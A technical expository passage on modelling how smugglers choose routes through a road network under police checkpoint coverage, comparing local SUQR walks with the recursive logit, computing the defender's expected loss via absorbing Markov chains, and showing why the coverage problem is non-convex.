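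$$q_{u \to v} = \frac{e^{-\lambda\,(C_{uv} + c(v))}}{\sum_{v'} e^{-\lambda\,(C_{uv'} + c(v'))}}.$$

The printed formula has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would make the highest-cost road the most likely, but the accompanying text makes clear that lower-cost roads should be more likely. If one exit leads to the target at a total cost of 3 and another at a total cost of 4, an attacker with $\lambda = 1$ takes the first 73 per cent of the time.

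A checkpoint far ahead raises $c(v)$ at the junctions before it, so attackers start to avoid it well in advance. A second version replaces cost with risk and makes the probability of moving to $v$ proportional to the best chance of evasion through $v$, raised to the power $\lambda$. This is the same formula with a cost of $-\log(1-x_{uv})$ for each road. With a single target, this attacker is therefore the perfectly rational one from the classical game, with errors added at each junction.

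The defender in the 2010 paper wants to make the attacker's journey as costly as possible. In one small example, the attacker has four routes, with costs of 9, 8, 8 and 8.01, and the first three share their last road. Closing that road is the best move against an attacker who always finds the cheapest route, because it raises the cost from 8 to 8.01. But if the attacker picks among the routes at random, the closure helps the attacker by lowering the average cost from 8.25 to 8.01, since it also removes the expensive route.

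Wang and colleagues object that the modeller has to choose the cost function in advance, and that the attacker can only follow a shortest path with noise. In the model, a junction's value also depends only on the best continuation from it, so a junction with one good road onward is worth as much as a junction with ten.

### Local SUQR and perceived risk ahead

Wang and colleagues wanted a walk that reacts to coverage and can also reflect whatever else draws smugglers to a place. In their local SUQR model, an attacker at $u$ moves to $v$ with probability

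$$q_{u \to v}(x) = \frac{e^{-\omega x_{uv} - \eta y_v + \Phi(v)}}{\sum_{v'} e^{-\omega x_{uv'} - \eta y_{v'} + \Phi(v')}},$$

where the sum runs over the nodes that the attacker can reach next. The first term is the coverage of the road to $v$, and $\Phi(v)$ is the attractiveness of $v$. The new term, $y_v$, is the risk that the attacker expects beyond $v$, and the weight $\eta$, zero or positive, measures how much the attacker cares about it.

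Suppose a smuggler can take a valley road or a ridge road. The valley road has no coverage on its first stretch and coverage of 0.9 on its second. The ridge road has coverage of 0.2 at the start and none afterwards. All attractiveness scores are zero and $\omega$ is 4. With $\eta = 0$, the smuggler looks only at the next stretch and picks the valley 69 per cent of the time. With $\eta = 4$, and $y_v$ equal to the probability of capture beyond $v$, the smuggler picks the valley 6 per cent of the time. If the defender loses 10 when the smuggler gets through, the expected loss is about 3.2 in the first case and 7.6 in the second. A defender who wrongly assumes a short-sighted attacker will therefore overestimate how much the coverage in the valley reduces the loss.

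Wang and colleagues let $y_v$ be calculated in any way that changes smoothly with the coverage, so that they can use calculus to improve the defence. For example, they suggest working out how attackers would move with $\eta = 0$ and then computing the chance of capture from each node onward. They also suggest using the shortest distance to any target. If that distance is in kilometres, it doesn't change with the coverage, so the attacker reacts only to the checkpoint on the next road.

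The attractiveness scores can also steer the attacker towards a target. *Automatically Learning Compact Quality-aware Surrogates for Optimization Problems* (Wang, Perrault and colleagues, 2020) describes a walk whose step probabilities depend on the coverage and attractiveness of each node. In the paper's simulations, a node's true attractiveness is proportional to its closeness to the nearest target, plus a random amount between −1 and 1 to represent the attackers' quirks. Attackers therefore tend to move towards targets even though the model has no separate term for future steps.

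### Why step-by-step choice can reproduce choice over routes

If the attacker scores a route by adding up the scores of its moves, we can turn logit choice over whole routes into an exactly equivalent walk. Let $g_{uv}$ be the score of the move from $u$ to $v$, for example $-\omega x_{uv} + \Phi(v)$, and let $Z_u$ be the sum of $e^{\text{score}}$ over all routes from $u$ to the target $t$. Every route from $u$ begins with a move to some neighbour $v$ and continues with a route from $v$. Grouping the routes by their first move gives

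$$Z_u = \sum_v e^{g_{uv}} Z_v, \qquad Z_t = 1.$$

An attacker who has reached $u$ moves on to $v$ with a probability equal to the share of $Z_u$ that comes from routes through $v$:

$$q_{u \to v} = \frac{e^{g_{uv}} Z_v}{Z_u} = \frac{e^{g_{uv} + \ln Z_v}}{\sum_{v'} e^{g_{uv'} + \ln Z_{v'}}}.$$

This is a logit choice among the exits from $u$, but the score of each exit now includes $\ln Z_v$, the value of continuing from $v$. To check that it gives back the route probabilities, we can multiply the steps along a route $s, v_1, v_2, \dots, t$:

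$$\frac{e^{g_{sv_1}} Z_{v_1}}{Z_s} \cdot \frac{e^{g_{v_1v_2}} Z_{v_2}}{Z_{v_1}} \cdots \frac{e^{g_{v_k t}} Z_t}{Z_{v_k}} = \frac{e^{\text{score of the route}}}{Z_s}.$$

Every $Z$ between the source and the target appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so they all cancel, leaving the logit rule over whole routes. If there are several targets, the modeller adds a dummy final node after them and uses each target's value as the score of the move from that target to the dummy node.

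In an example where all scores are zero, the attacker can go from $s$ to $a$, which has one road to $t$, or to $b$, which has two. A logit choice over routes gives each of the three routes probability 1/3. A logit choice over exits that leaves out the value of continuing gives each exit 1/2, so the routes get 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The recursion gives $Z_a = 1$, $Z_b = 2$ and $Z_s = 1 + 2 = 3$. The attacker therefore goes to $a$ with probability 1/3 and to $b$ with probability 2/3, then takes each road from $b$ with equal probability, so each route again has 1/3.

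Transport researchers call this model the recursive logit. Zimmermann and Frejinger credit it to Fosgerau and colleagues (2013), and trace the idea of modelling route choice without listing the routes to a 1971 traffic model by Dial. In machine learning, Ziebart and colleagues had developed an equivalent model in 2008 to infer taxi drivers' preferences from their routes. *Constrained Recursive Logit for Route Choice Analysis* (2025) presents the recursive logit as a special case of dynamic discrete choice, a family of models that economists use for sequential decisions, such as when to replace a bus engine.

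In Zimmermann and Frejinger's interpretation, a driver at each junction notices things about the roads ahead that the modeller can't see, such as a queue or a bad smell, and chooses the best exit, knowing that there will be similar surprises at later junctions. The value $\ln Z_v$ is, apart from a constant, what the driver expects to gain from $v$ onward. So the route probabilities are the same whether an attacker planned the whole trip at home or decided at every junction, as long as each decision takes proper account of the roads that come after.

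Mai and colleagues brought the recursive logit into network interdiction. They describe it as a logit choice of the next node by its immediate payoff, and say that under some specific settings this corresponds to a logit choice over routes. The example with three routes shows that the two models do not agree in general. They agree only if, at every junction, all the exits have the same $Z$, as in a perfectly regular tree of roads. The loose wording doesn't affect their results, because their calculations use the recursion for $Z$. Their version assigns the score to the node the attacker is leaving, so the score is the same for every exit and the choice at each junction depends entirely on the value of continuing.

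### How the two kinds of attacker react to a new checkpoint

Wang and colleagues write that, under local SUQR too, the probability of a route is exponential in its total coverage. Multiplying the step probabilities along a route $\alpha$ gives

$$q_\alpha(x) = \frac{e^{-\omega \sum x_{uv} - \eta \sum y_v + \sum \Phi(v)}}{\prod_{u} N_u(x)},$$

where the sums run over the moves on the route and $N_u(x)$ is the denominator of the logit rule at each node $u$ that the attacker leaves. The numerator is indeed exponential in the total coverage. But each $N_u$ depends on the number of exits from $u$ and on the coverage of roads that the route doesn't use. In the example with all scores zero, the three routes have the same total coverage, and one is twice as likely as each of the others.

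The denominators also change how attackers respond to the defence. Suppose the defender puts coverage of 0.5 on one of the two roads from $b$ to $t$, and $\omega$ is 4. The table gives the forecasts for four attackers.

| Attacker | Route through $a$, before and after | Open road from $b$, before and after | Guarded road from $b$, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local SUQR, no risk term | 50% → 50% | 25% → 44% | 25% → 6% |
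| Local SUQR, $\eta = 4$ | 50% → 56% | 25% → 39% | 25% → 5% |
| Local SUQR, no risk term, $\Phi(b) = \ln 2$ | 33% → 33% | 33% → 59% | 33% → 8% |
| Recursive logit | 33% → 47% | 33% → 47% | 33% → 6% |

Without the risk term, an attacker at $s$ doesn't notice the new checkpoint beyond $b$, so every attacker it deters takes the other road from $b$. With $\eta = 4$ and $y_v$ calculated by the first of Wang and colleagues' methods, some attackers move to $a$ instead. In the recursive logit, the displaced attackers divide equally between the two open routes, because the odds between any two routes depend only on those two routes' scores.

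The third row shows why it can be hard to choose between the models from data. An attractiveness of $\ln 2$ at $b$ exactly offsets the missing value of continuing, so the local model gives the same forecast as the recursive logit before the defender adds the checkpoint. On any network with fixed coverage, adding $\ln Z_v$ to each node's attractiveness makes the two forecasts match. We therefore can't use seizures from years in which the police never changed their patrols to determine which kind of attacker we have. The forecasts differ after the patrols change because $Z_v$ depends on the coverage, while $\Phi(v)$ stays fixed.

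The recursion works only for scores that add up along the route. Of the features that Ford and colleagues use, the number of edges adds up this way, and so does the reward, which the modeller can attach to the final move. The probability of capture and the best-connected junction do not. For example, three roads with coverage of 0.6 each add up to 1.8, but a probability of capture cannot exceed 1. A modeller who wants both the recursion and a sensible treatment of risk could score each road as $\lambda \log(1 - x_{uv})$, which adds up to $\lambda$ times the logarithm of the product formula for getting through. With this score, however, an attacker would never take a road with coverage of 1, even by mistake.

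### Cycles

Real road networks are full of loops, and an attacker can go round a loop any number of times, so there are infinitely many routes from source to target. Suppose we add a road from $b$ back to $s$ in the example, still with all scores zero. The recursion then requires $Z_b = 2 + Z_s$ and $Z_s = 1 + Z_b$, which together give $Z_s = 3 + Z_s$, and no number satisfies this. The recursion has no solution because the infinitely many routes are all equally good, and the logit rule can't divide a total probability of 1 equally among them.

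The sum stays finite if each trip round a loop lowers a route's score enough. In another small example by Zimmermann and Frejinger, a route's score is minus its length, and the network has one loop, of length 3.5. Each trip round the loop multiplies the route's weight by $e^{-3.5}$, about 0.03, so the weights form a geometric series with a finite sum. In the resulting forecast, 97 per cent of travellers never go round the loop, about 3 per cent go round once, and fewer than one in a thousand go round more than once.

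Loops that would each leave the sum finite on their own can make it diverge together. If two separate loops pass through the same junction and each multiplies the weight by 0.6, the combined factor is 1.2 and the sum diverges. In general, the sum is finite only if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix with entries $e^{g_{uv}}$ is below 1. Mai and colleagues prove that the recursion has a unique solution on any network without cycles, though some networks with cycles also have one. Coverage only lowers the scores, so if the sum is finite with no checkpoints, it is finite for every defence.

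Attractiveness scores are harder to use in a logit choice over routes than travel costs, because they need not be negative. Adding a constant to every $\Phi(v)$ changes nothing in local SUQR, just as in the choice among targets, but in a logit choice over routes the constant is added once per move. Adding 1 to every node's score multiplies the odds of a five-move route against a two-move route by $e^3$, or about 20, and on a network with loops it can make the sum over routes infinite. Scores from a fitted local model therefore can't simply be used in a recursive logit.

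The local walk has no such difficulty. At each junction the attacker chooses among a finite number of exits, so the probabilities always add up to 1. With the extra road from $b$ back to $s$, an attacker whose scores are all zero arrives through $a$ with probability 0.6 and by each of the two roads from $b$ with probability 0.2. The walk only needs some way to end, and Gutfraind and colleagues require in their 2009 model that every node either have a chance of eventually leading to the target or be a dead end.

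A walk that is sure to end may still take unrealistically long. If the road to the target has ten equal stretches and all scores are zero, the attacker is as likely to turn back as to go on at each junction, and the trip takes 100 moves on average. Bekhor and Toledo, cited by Zimmermann and Frejinger, call routes with loops behaviourally unrealistic. Zimmermann and Frejinger reply that such routes have very small probabilities in practice, and that a modeller can simulate trips and discard those with loops. This reply is fair for fitted models of commuters, which penalise every extra kilometre, but weaker for a local walk whose scores don't penalise distance.

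Loops also make the product formula overestimate the chance of capture. If a smuggler crosses a road with coverage 0.2 three times in one trip, the formula gives a 51 per cent chance of getting through. The true chance is 80 per cent, because the road either has a checkpoint that day or doesn't. The formula would be right only if the police redrew the checkpoints between crossings.

One fix is to forbid moves away from the target. The non-retreating evader in Gutfraind and colleagues' 2010 paper moves only to nodes whose remaining route has a lower total weight than the current node's. It never visits a node twice, so in a network of n nodes it makes at most n − 1 moves. This also rules out sensible detours, such as driving back a little to avoid a checkpoint. The assumption may be easier to defend in computer networks. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based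 Attackers* (Kouam and Rass, 2026) uses a graph without cycles on the grounds that an intruder wouldn't go in circles after an exploit has worked.

### Routes that overlap

Near-duplicates, like the two ferry piers, are common on a road network because two routes can differ by a single street. In the example, both routes through $b$ share the road from $s$ to $b$. If that road is a hundred kilometres long and the two roads from $b$ to the target are a kilometre each, most people would say there are two ways to the target and expect about half of the smugglers on each. If $b$ is just outside the source, there are three ways, and a third on each seems right. The plain logit rule over routes puts a third of the smugglers on each route in both cases.

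A checkpoint on the shared road that stops every attacker who reaches it catches two thirds of all attackers under the logit rule over routes and half under the local rule. A defender who assumes the logit rule when attackers follow the local rule will overestimate the share it catches by a third.

The usual correction is the path size logit, which *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) describes as arguably the most common route choice model in the literature. The model multiplies the weight of each route by a factor, raised to a power that the modeller estimates. A stretch of road counts fully towards the factor if only one route uses it, and half if two routes share it. If the shared road makes up 90 per cent of the length of both routes through $b$, their factor is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. With a power of 1, the shares are 48, 26 and 26 per cent.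 If the shared road makes up only 10 per cent, the factor is 0.95 and the shares are close to a third each. However, the correction needs a list of routes to count the overlaps, so the modeller faces the problems of choosing one.

A random-walk model can account for overlapping paths without listing them. The discounted recursive logit does this by multiplying the value of continuing by a number $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. In the example, the weight of $b$ relative to $a$ becomes $2^\gamma$. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives the ordinary recursive logit, and $\gamma = 0$ gives the purely local choice. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the shares are 41, 29 and 29 per cent, the same as for the bridge and the two ferry piers with a nest parameter of 0.5, because the two roads from $b$ form a nest. A modeller who is unsure how far ahead attackers think could estimate $\gamma$ from data instead of choosing one extreme.

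*A Recursive Logit Model with Choice Aversion* (2020) instead penalises junctions with many exits. The traveller looks ahead all the way to the target but dislikes having to choose, so each node lowers a route's utility by a multiple of the logarithm of the node's number of exits. With a multiple of 1, each route through $b$ in the example loses $\ln 2$, which brings the shares back to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

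The nested recursive logit allows routes that share roads to have correlated random terms, but it is much slower to fit. Zimmermann and Frejinger report a study of cyclists on a network of about 42,000 links, where the ordinary recursive logit took one hour to estimate and the nested version took 336 hours. Mai and colleagues use the ordinary version for their attacker, so their model sends extra attackers towards junctions with many ways onward, even if those ways are almost the same.

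### Walks without memory

In all the walks so far, the probability of the next move depends only on the current node, not on how the attacker got there. Suppose smugglers from the north and the south pass through the same junction. Those from the north always go to target A, and those from the south always go to target B. If the two groups are the same size, half of the traffic at the junction goes to each target. A walk fitted to this traffic sends half of the northern smugglers to B, although they all go to A. If the defender guards the northern approach, the model wrongly forecasts a drop in attacks on both targets.

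Mixing several types of attacker, as Gutfraind and colleagues do, solves this if the modeller knows the types. Each type gets its own target and its own table of moves. The recursive logit of Zimmermann and Frejinger likewise computes a separate value of continuing for each destination. They also treat the road the driver has just taken as the current position, so the score of a move can depend on the angle of the turn. A smuggling model could make U-turns unlikely in the same way. This method needs one position per road instead of one per junction.

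A logit choice over routes is also memoryless if the scores add up along the route, which is why the recursion can reproduce it. The model of Ford and colleagues is not memoryless, because it scores the total probability of capture, so one more checkpoint matters less on a route that is already dangerous. For example, an attacker with a weight of −4 on capture might reach a junction with one open exit and one with coverage of 0.4. If the road to the junction had no coverage, the attacker takes the guarded exit 17 per cent of the time. If that road had coverage of 0.5, the guarded exit adds only 0.2 to the total risk, and the attacker takes it 31 per cent of the time. An attacker who decides afresh at the junction would ignore the risk already taken, so this model fits a smuggler who chose the whole route in advance.

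Kouam and Rass raise the same question for perfectly rational intruders in computer networks. In an earlier game called Cut-The-Rope, the intruder commits to one path before the game begins. Kouam and Rass consider this too rigid for skilled intruders, who study the defences first and then decide at each compromised machine where to go next. On a fixed road map, choosing step by step makes no difference to an attacker who never errs and already knows every coverage probability, because every part of a best route is itself a best route. It matters when the attacker learns something along the way, such as where today's checkpoints are. The attacker in local SUQR and in the recursive logit knows only the coverage probabilities, so neither model lets the smuggler turn round at a junction on seeing a checkpoint ahead.

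## Computing the defender's expected loss

The defender's expected loss is a sum over every route from a source to a target, and a map with loops has infinitely many routes. Wang notes that nobody can compute this sum exactly for an arbitrary pattern of route choice, but that it becomes manageable if the attacker is memoryless. For the random walks, and for a logit choice over whole routes in which a route's score is the sum of its moves' scores, solving linear equations gives the loss without listing the routes.

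### The trip as an absorbing Markov chain

An attacker at node $u$ picks the road to $v$ with probability $q_{u \to v}(x)$ and meets a checkpoint on it with probability $x_{uv}$, so the attacker reaches $v$ with probability $q_{u \to v}(x)\,(1 - x_{uv})$. Wang and colleagues assign the remaining probability, $\sum_v q_{u \to v}(x)\,x_{uv}$, to an extra capture state. The process is memoryless and ends when the attacker reaches a target or the capture state, so it is an absorbing Markov chain.

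If we list the ordinary nodes first, and then the targets and the capture state, the probabilities of a single move form the matrix

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} Q & R \\ 0 & I \end{pmatrix}.$$

$Q$ contains the probabilities of moving between ordinary nodes, and $R$ those of moving from an ordinary node to a target or to capture. The identity matrix $I$ means that the attacker stays in place after reaching a target or being captured.

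The entries of $Q^n$ are the probabilities that the attacker is at each ordinary node after $n$ moves, still free and still travelling. To end the trip in a particular final state, the attacker makes some number of moves between ordinary nodes, possibly none, and then one move into that state. Adding up over all possible numbers of moves gives

$$B = R + QR + Q^2R + \dots = (I + Q + Q^2 + \dots)\,R = (I - Q)^{-1}R.$$

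The last step is the matrix version of a geometric series. Multiplying $I + Q + \dots + Q^n$ by $I - Q$ leaves $I - Q^{n+1}$, and $Q^{n+1}$ shrinks to zero because the trip is sure to end. The entry of $B$ in row $u$ and column $k$ is the probability that an attacker who starts at $u$ ends in state $k$. If $\pi_u$ is the probability that the attacker starts at $u$, and $L$ lists the loss in each final state, with zero for capture, then

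$$\text{Loss}(x) = \pi^\top B\,L = \pi^\top (I - Q)^{-1} R\,L.$$

Suppose that two roads lead from $s$, one to $a$ and one to $b$. From $a$ the only road goes to the target $t$. From $b$ one road goes to $t$ and another back to $s$. The defender puts coverage of 0.5 on the road from $a$ to $t$, and an attacker at $s$ or $b$ is equally likely to take either exit. With the nodes in the order $s, a, b$, and with $t$ before capture, the matrices are

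$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The attacker reaches $t$ after two moves with probability 0.5, after four moves with probability 0.125, and after six with probability 0.031. Each probability is a quarter of the one before, because the attacker has a one in four chance of going round the loop. The probabilities sum to 0.5/(1 − 0.25), or two thirds. If the target is worth 10 to the defender, the expected loss is 6.67.

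Gutfraind and colleagues, in their 2009 paper on unreactive attackers, drop captured attackers from the matrix, so its rows add up to less than 1. They note that these attackers could instead be sent to a "jail node", which is the same as the capture state. Their formula also covers checkpoints that stop a passing attacker only with probability $d$, in which case the chance of arriving at $v$ becomes $q_{u \to v}(1 - d\,x_{uv})$. With several types of attacker, the defender repeats the calculation for each type and averages the results, weighted by each type's probability.

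The entries of $(I - Q)^{-1}$ are the expected numbers of visits to each node before the trip ends. In the example, an attacker who starts at $s$ visits $s$ 4/3 times on average, and $a$ and $b$ 2/3 times each. In their 2010 paper, Gutfraind and colleagues multiply the expected visits by the step probabilities to get the expected number of times the attacker crosses each road. They then multiply each road's expected crossings by its cost and add the results to get the expected cost of the journey.

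On networks with loops, the chain overestimates the chance of capture for the same reason as the product formula.

### What the calculation costs

The defender doesn't need the whole inverse matrix. Let $V_u$ be the expected loss from an attacker who is now at $u$, with $V_t = L(t)$ at a target. The attacker's next move gives

$$V_u = \sum_v q_{u \to v}(x)\,(1 - x_{uv})\,V_v,$$

which is one linear equation for each node. Solving $n$ such equations by Gaussian elimination, the standard textbook method, takes about $\tfrac{2}{3}n^3$ arithmetic operations, according to Gutfraind and colleagues. For the graph with 20 nodes and 6.6 × 10¹⁸ paths without loops, that is about 5,300 operations. For a map the size of southern Mumbai, with 250 intersections, it is about 10 million, which takes an ordinary laptop a fraction of a second.

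The calculation is easier still for the non-retreating evader, who only moves closer to the target, so we can solve the equations one node at a time in order of distance from the target, starting with the nearest. Gutfraind and colleagues show that the computation time then grows with the square of the number of nodes instead of the cube.

To improve a defence, the defender also needs to know how the loss responds to a little more coverage on each road. Differentiating the inverse gives

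$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_e}(I-Q)^{-1} = (I-Q)^{-1}\,\frac{\partial Q}{\partial x_e}\,(I-Q)^{-1}.$$

Working this out separately for each of Mumbai's 600 streets would be wasteful. The factor on the left, multiplied by $\pi^\top$, is the vector of expected visits, which we can call $n$. The factor on the right, multiplied by $RL$, is the vector $V$. These two vectors come from two sets of linear equations, and with them every derivative is a short sum, however many roads there are. For local SUQR without a risk term, the result is

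$$\frac{\partial\,\text{Loss}}{\partial x_{uv}} = -\,n_u\,q_{u \to v}\Big[V_v + \omega\big((1-x_{uv})V_v - V_u\big)\Big].$$

The term $V_v$ is the loss the defender avoids by catching an attacker on this road. The term with $\omega$ measures deterrence, the effect of extra coverage pushing some attackers onto the other roads from $u$. Deterrence helps the defender if the road to $v$ is more harmful than the average exit from $u$, and hurts otherwise.

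If the attacker also considers the risk further ahead, coverage on one road changes the choices at junctions well before it, and the defender has to differentiate the risk term too. Second derivatives take much more computation, because there is one for every pair of roads, or about 180,000 for 600 streets. Wang and colleagues, whose learning method uses second derivatives, say computing them is usually the main bottleneck when the loss function is complex.

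### Adding up the weights of routes

A logit choice over whole routes needs one extra step. The weight of a route is $e$ raised to its score, and $Z_u$ is the total weight of all routes from $u$ to the end. If $M$ is the matrix with entries $e^{g_{uv}}$, where $g_{uv}$ is the score of the move from $u$ to $v$, the recursion for $Z$ becomes

$$Z = MZ + b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Z = (I - M)^{-1}b,$$

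where $b$ is 1 at the end node and 0 elsewhere. The attacker moves from $u$ to $v$ with probability $M_{uv}Z_v/Z_u$. The defender puts these probabilities into $Q$ and $R$ and continues as before. The path-level model therefore costs one more set of linear equations than the local one.

Mai and colleagues go directly from weights to the probability that the attacker passes a given node $w$. They define $Y_{u \to w}$ as the total weight of all routes from $u$ to $w$, which satisfies a similar recursion:

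$$Y_{u \to w} = \sum_v e^{g_{uv}}\,Y_{v \to w}, \qquad Y_{w \to w} = 1.$$

Every route through $w$ consists of a part before $w$ and a part after it. The scores of the two parts add, so their weights multiply, and the probability that an attacker from $s$ passes $w$ is

$$\frac{Y_{s \to w}\,Z_w}{Z_s}.$$

The equations for $Z$ and for every $Y$ share the matrix $I - M$ and differ only in their right-hand sides, so Mai and colleagues solve them as a single system. They also need the gradient with respect to every critical node. To compute it, they recommend automatic differentiation, in which software applies the chain rule to each step of the calculation, which they say is faster than evaluating their formula directly.

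In their model, the defender's loss is the sum, over the critical nodes, of the loss at each node times the probability that the attacker passes it. This suits an attacker who can strike several places in one trip, but it doesn't model checkpoints that end the trip. Suppose an attacker passes two critical nodes in a row, each with coverage of 0.5 and a loss of 10 when unprotected. The sum gives a loss of 5 + 5 = 10, because the attacker always continues to the second node. If protection at the first node ended the trip, the attacker would reach the second only half the time, and the loss would be 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. For such checkpoints, the defender should use the absorbing chain.

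If the network has cycles, the linear system for $Y$ counts a route once for every visit to $w$. The formula then gives the expected number of visits, which can be more than 1, instead of the probability that the attacker visits $w$. Mai and colleagues test their method on networks without cycles, where the two are equal.

### When the weights have no finite sum

The matrix $I - Q$ always has an inverse if the walk is sure to end, because the entries of $Q$ are probabilities. The entries of $M$ are weights, which can be any positive numbers, so on a network with loops the recursion can fail. Tran, Mai and Ha (2025), in *Equilibrium-Constrained Estimation of Recursive Logit Choice Models*, work out a small case. A traveller at $s$ can go to $a$ or $b$, and from either can go on to the destination or back to $s$. If $S$ is the sum of the weights of the two round trips, then

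$$Z_s = \frac{\text{weight of the two direct routes}}{1 - S},$$

and a valid solution exists only if $S$ is below 1.

A computer may not report the failure. Suppose each move back to $s$ has a weight of 0.6 and every other move a weight of 1, so that $S = 1.2$. The equations still have a solution, $Z_s = -10$ and $Z_a = -5$, but it gives an attacker at $a$ a probability of 0.6 × (−10)/(−5) = 1.2 of returning to $s$ and −0.2 of going on to the destination. Using these numbers in the chain would give the defender a meaningless loss, so any program that uses this method should check the weights first.

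Tran and colleagues also give an example where the problem remains for every value of $\beta$. One road feature adds $\beta$ to the score of each move on one loop and subtracts $\beta$ from each move on the other. The round trips then have weights $e^{2\beta}$ and $e^{-2\beta}$, which always sum to at least 2.

Oyama (2022), in *Capturing positive network attributes during the estimation of recursive logit models*, cites Mai and Frejinger's proof that a solution exists if the weights of the exits at every node add up to less than 1. At a junction with three equally good exits, each must therefore have a score below −1.1. Attractiveness scores can easily break this condition, since two uncovered exits with an attractiveness of 0 have weights that add up to 2. The condition is stricter than necessary, and networks without loops don't need it, but it is quick to check.

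Transport researchers often avoid the problem by using only features that deter travellers, such as distance. Oyama wanted to include street greenery, which attracts pedestrians, and so capped the number of moves in a trip. With a cap, the traveller can be at a node only if enough moves remain to reach the destination. The modeller computes a separate $Z$ for each node and each number of moves already made, and every $Z$ is finite on any network. Oyama could then measure greenery's positive effect on real pedestrians' routes, while the ordinary model had numerical problems.

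A security modeller could do the same with attractive junctions, but the forecast may then depend heavily on the cap. In the earlier network with a road from $b$ back to $s$, if all scores are zero, a cap of four moves leaves four equally likely routes, two of which go round the loop. A cap of six moves leaves six equally likely routes, four of which go round the loop. The share of attackers who use the loop rises from a half to two thirds only because the cap is higher. The cap works better if the model already penalises loops and the modeller can set the cap from the longest trips in the data.

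### The same coverage under two models

The two models can give very different results for the same defence, even on a network with four roads and no loops. One road leads from $s$ to $a$ and another from $s$ to $b$, and a single road leads from each of these to the target $t$. The coverage weight $\omega$ is 4, all attractiveness scores are 0, the loss at the target is 10, and the defender has a budget of 0.5. The local SUQR attacker has no risk term. The path-level attacker scores a route at −4 times its total coverage.

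| Coverage | Expected loss, local SUQR without look-ahead | Expected loss, path-level logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| 0.5 on $s$–$a$ | 9.40 | 9.40 |
| 0.25 on $s$–$a$ and 0.25 on $s$–$b$ | 7.50 | 7.50 |
| 0.5 on $a$–$t$ | 7.50 | 9.40 |
| 0.12 on $s$–$a$ and 0.38 on $b$–$t$ | 7.19 | 8.12 |

With coverage of 0.5 on the road from $s$ to $a$, the exits from $s$ score −2 and 0 under local SUQR. The attacker goes to $a$ with probability $e^{-2}/(e^{-2}+1)$, or 0.119, and the checkpoint stops half of these attackers. The loss is 10 × (0.881 + 0.119 × 0.5) = 9.40. In the path-level model, $Z_a = Z_b = 1$ and $Z_s = e^{-2} + 1$, which gives the same 0.119. The loss is high because the defender has put all the coverage on a road that most attackers now avoid. If the defender splits the coverage evenly over the two first roads, attackers are equally likely to take either, so the checkpoints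 stop a quarter of them and the loss falls to 7.50.

The models give different losses when the defender moves the coverage of 0.5 to the road from $a$ to $t$. A short-sighted attacker at $s$ sees two uncovered roads and goes to $a$ half the time. The only exit from $a$ is the covered road, so the attacker takes it whatever its coverage. The checkpoint stops half of these attackers, and the loss is 7.50. In the path-level model, $Z_a$ falls to $e^{-2}$, so only 12 per cent of attackers go to $a$ and the loss is 9.40. Only the total coverage of each route affects the path-level attacker's choice, so a checkpoint at the end of a route deters as much as one at the start. Adding the risk term to local SUQR, with $\eta = 4$ and the risk at $a$ set to the 0.5 chance of capture beyond it, also gives 9.40.

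Under the short-sighted model, coverage deep in the network catches attackers without deterring them, so a defender who relied on the model would put coverage there. If the defender used a budget of 1 to close the road from $a$ to $t$ completely, the predicted loss would be 5, because half of the attackers would still go to $a$ and be caught. If attackers compared whole routes instead, almost all of them would go through $b$, and the loss would be 9.82.

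The last row of the table is the best defence against the short-sighted attacker. Light coverage at the entrance to $a$ pushes attackers towards $b$, where the second road is more heavily covered. The derivative formula shows why this works. Suppose the defender has put 0.25 on $a$–$t$ and is deciding where to put the next 0.01 of coverage. It would lower the loss by 0.05 on either of the last roads, but by 0.075 on $s$–$b$, because some of the attackers it turns away would meet the checkpoint on $a$–$t$.

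An attacker who compares whole routes sees a total coverage of 0.12 on the route through $a$ and 0.38 on the other, and takes the route through $a$ 74 per cent of the time. The defender expects a loss of 7.19 but suffers 8.12. Against a mix of short-sighted attackers and attackers who plan whole routes, this defence beats the even split over the first two roads only if more than about two thirds are short-sighted. Putting all the coverage on $a$–$t$ does not beat the even split for any mix.

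The case for hiding coverage therefore depends on the assumption that attackers are short-sighted. That assumption fits badly with a Stackelberg game, in which the attacker knows the coverage of every road before setting out. An attacker who knows that the road beyond $a$ has a checkpoint half the time, and goes to $a$ as readily as before, is ignoring useful information. Wang and colleagues set $\eta$ to zero in their experiments for simplicity, so their simulated attackers all behave this way, and we can't tell from their results whether hidden coverage would work against real smugglers.

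## Why the defender's problem is non-convex and hard

Solving the linear equations gives the expected loss for one given coverage in a fraction of a second, but the defender still has to choose the coverage. One way is to start with some coverage and repeatedly shift a little protection to wherever it lowers the loss, until no small shift helps. If the loss is convex, meaning that averaging two defences never gives a loss above the average of their two losses, this procedure ends at the best defence. Otherwise, it can stop at a local minimum, where no small shift helps but a quite different defence would do better.

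The loss can be non-convex for two unrelated reasons. An attacker may pass several checkpoints on one trip, and may change route when the coverage changes.

### Several checkpoints on one route

Suppose the only road to the target $t$ runs from $s$ through a junction $m$. Of the smugglers, 90 per cent start at $s$ and 10 per cent at $m$, and the defender loses 1 for each smuggler who reaches $t$. The defender has a budget of 0.8 and puts $x$ on the stretch from $m$ to $t$ and the remaining $0.8 - x$ on the stretch from $s$ to $m$. The smugglers have no choice of road, so this example involves no model of behaviour.

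A smuggler from $s$ gets past the first stretch with probability $1-(0.8-x)$, or $0.2+x$, and past the last stretch with probability $1-x$. The expected loss is

$$0.9\,(0.2+x)(1-x) + 0.1\,(1-x) = 0.28 + 0.62x - 0.9x^2.$$

| Coverage $x$ on the last stretch | Coverage on the first stretch | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.37 |
| 0.344 | 0.456 | 0.39 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.33 |
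| 0.8 | 0 | 0.20 |

Both ends are local minima because the slope of the loss, $0.62 - 1.8x$, is positive below $x = 0.344$ and negative above it. A defender who starts below 0.344 and improves step by step therefore moves all the coverage to the first stretch and ends with a loss of 0.28, 40 per cent more than the best possible.

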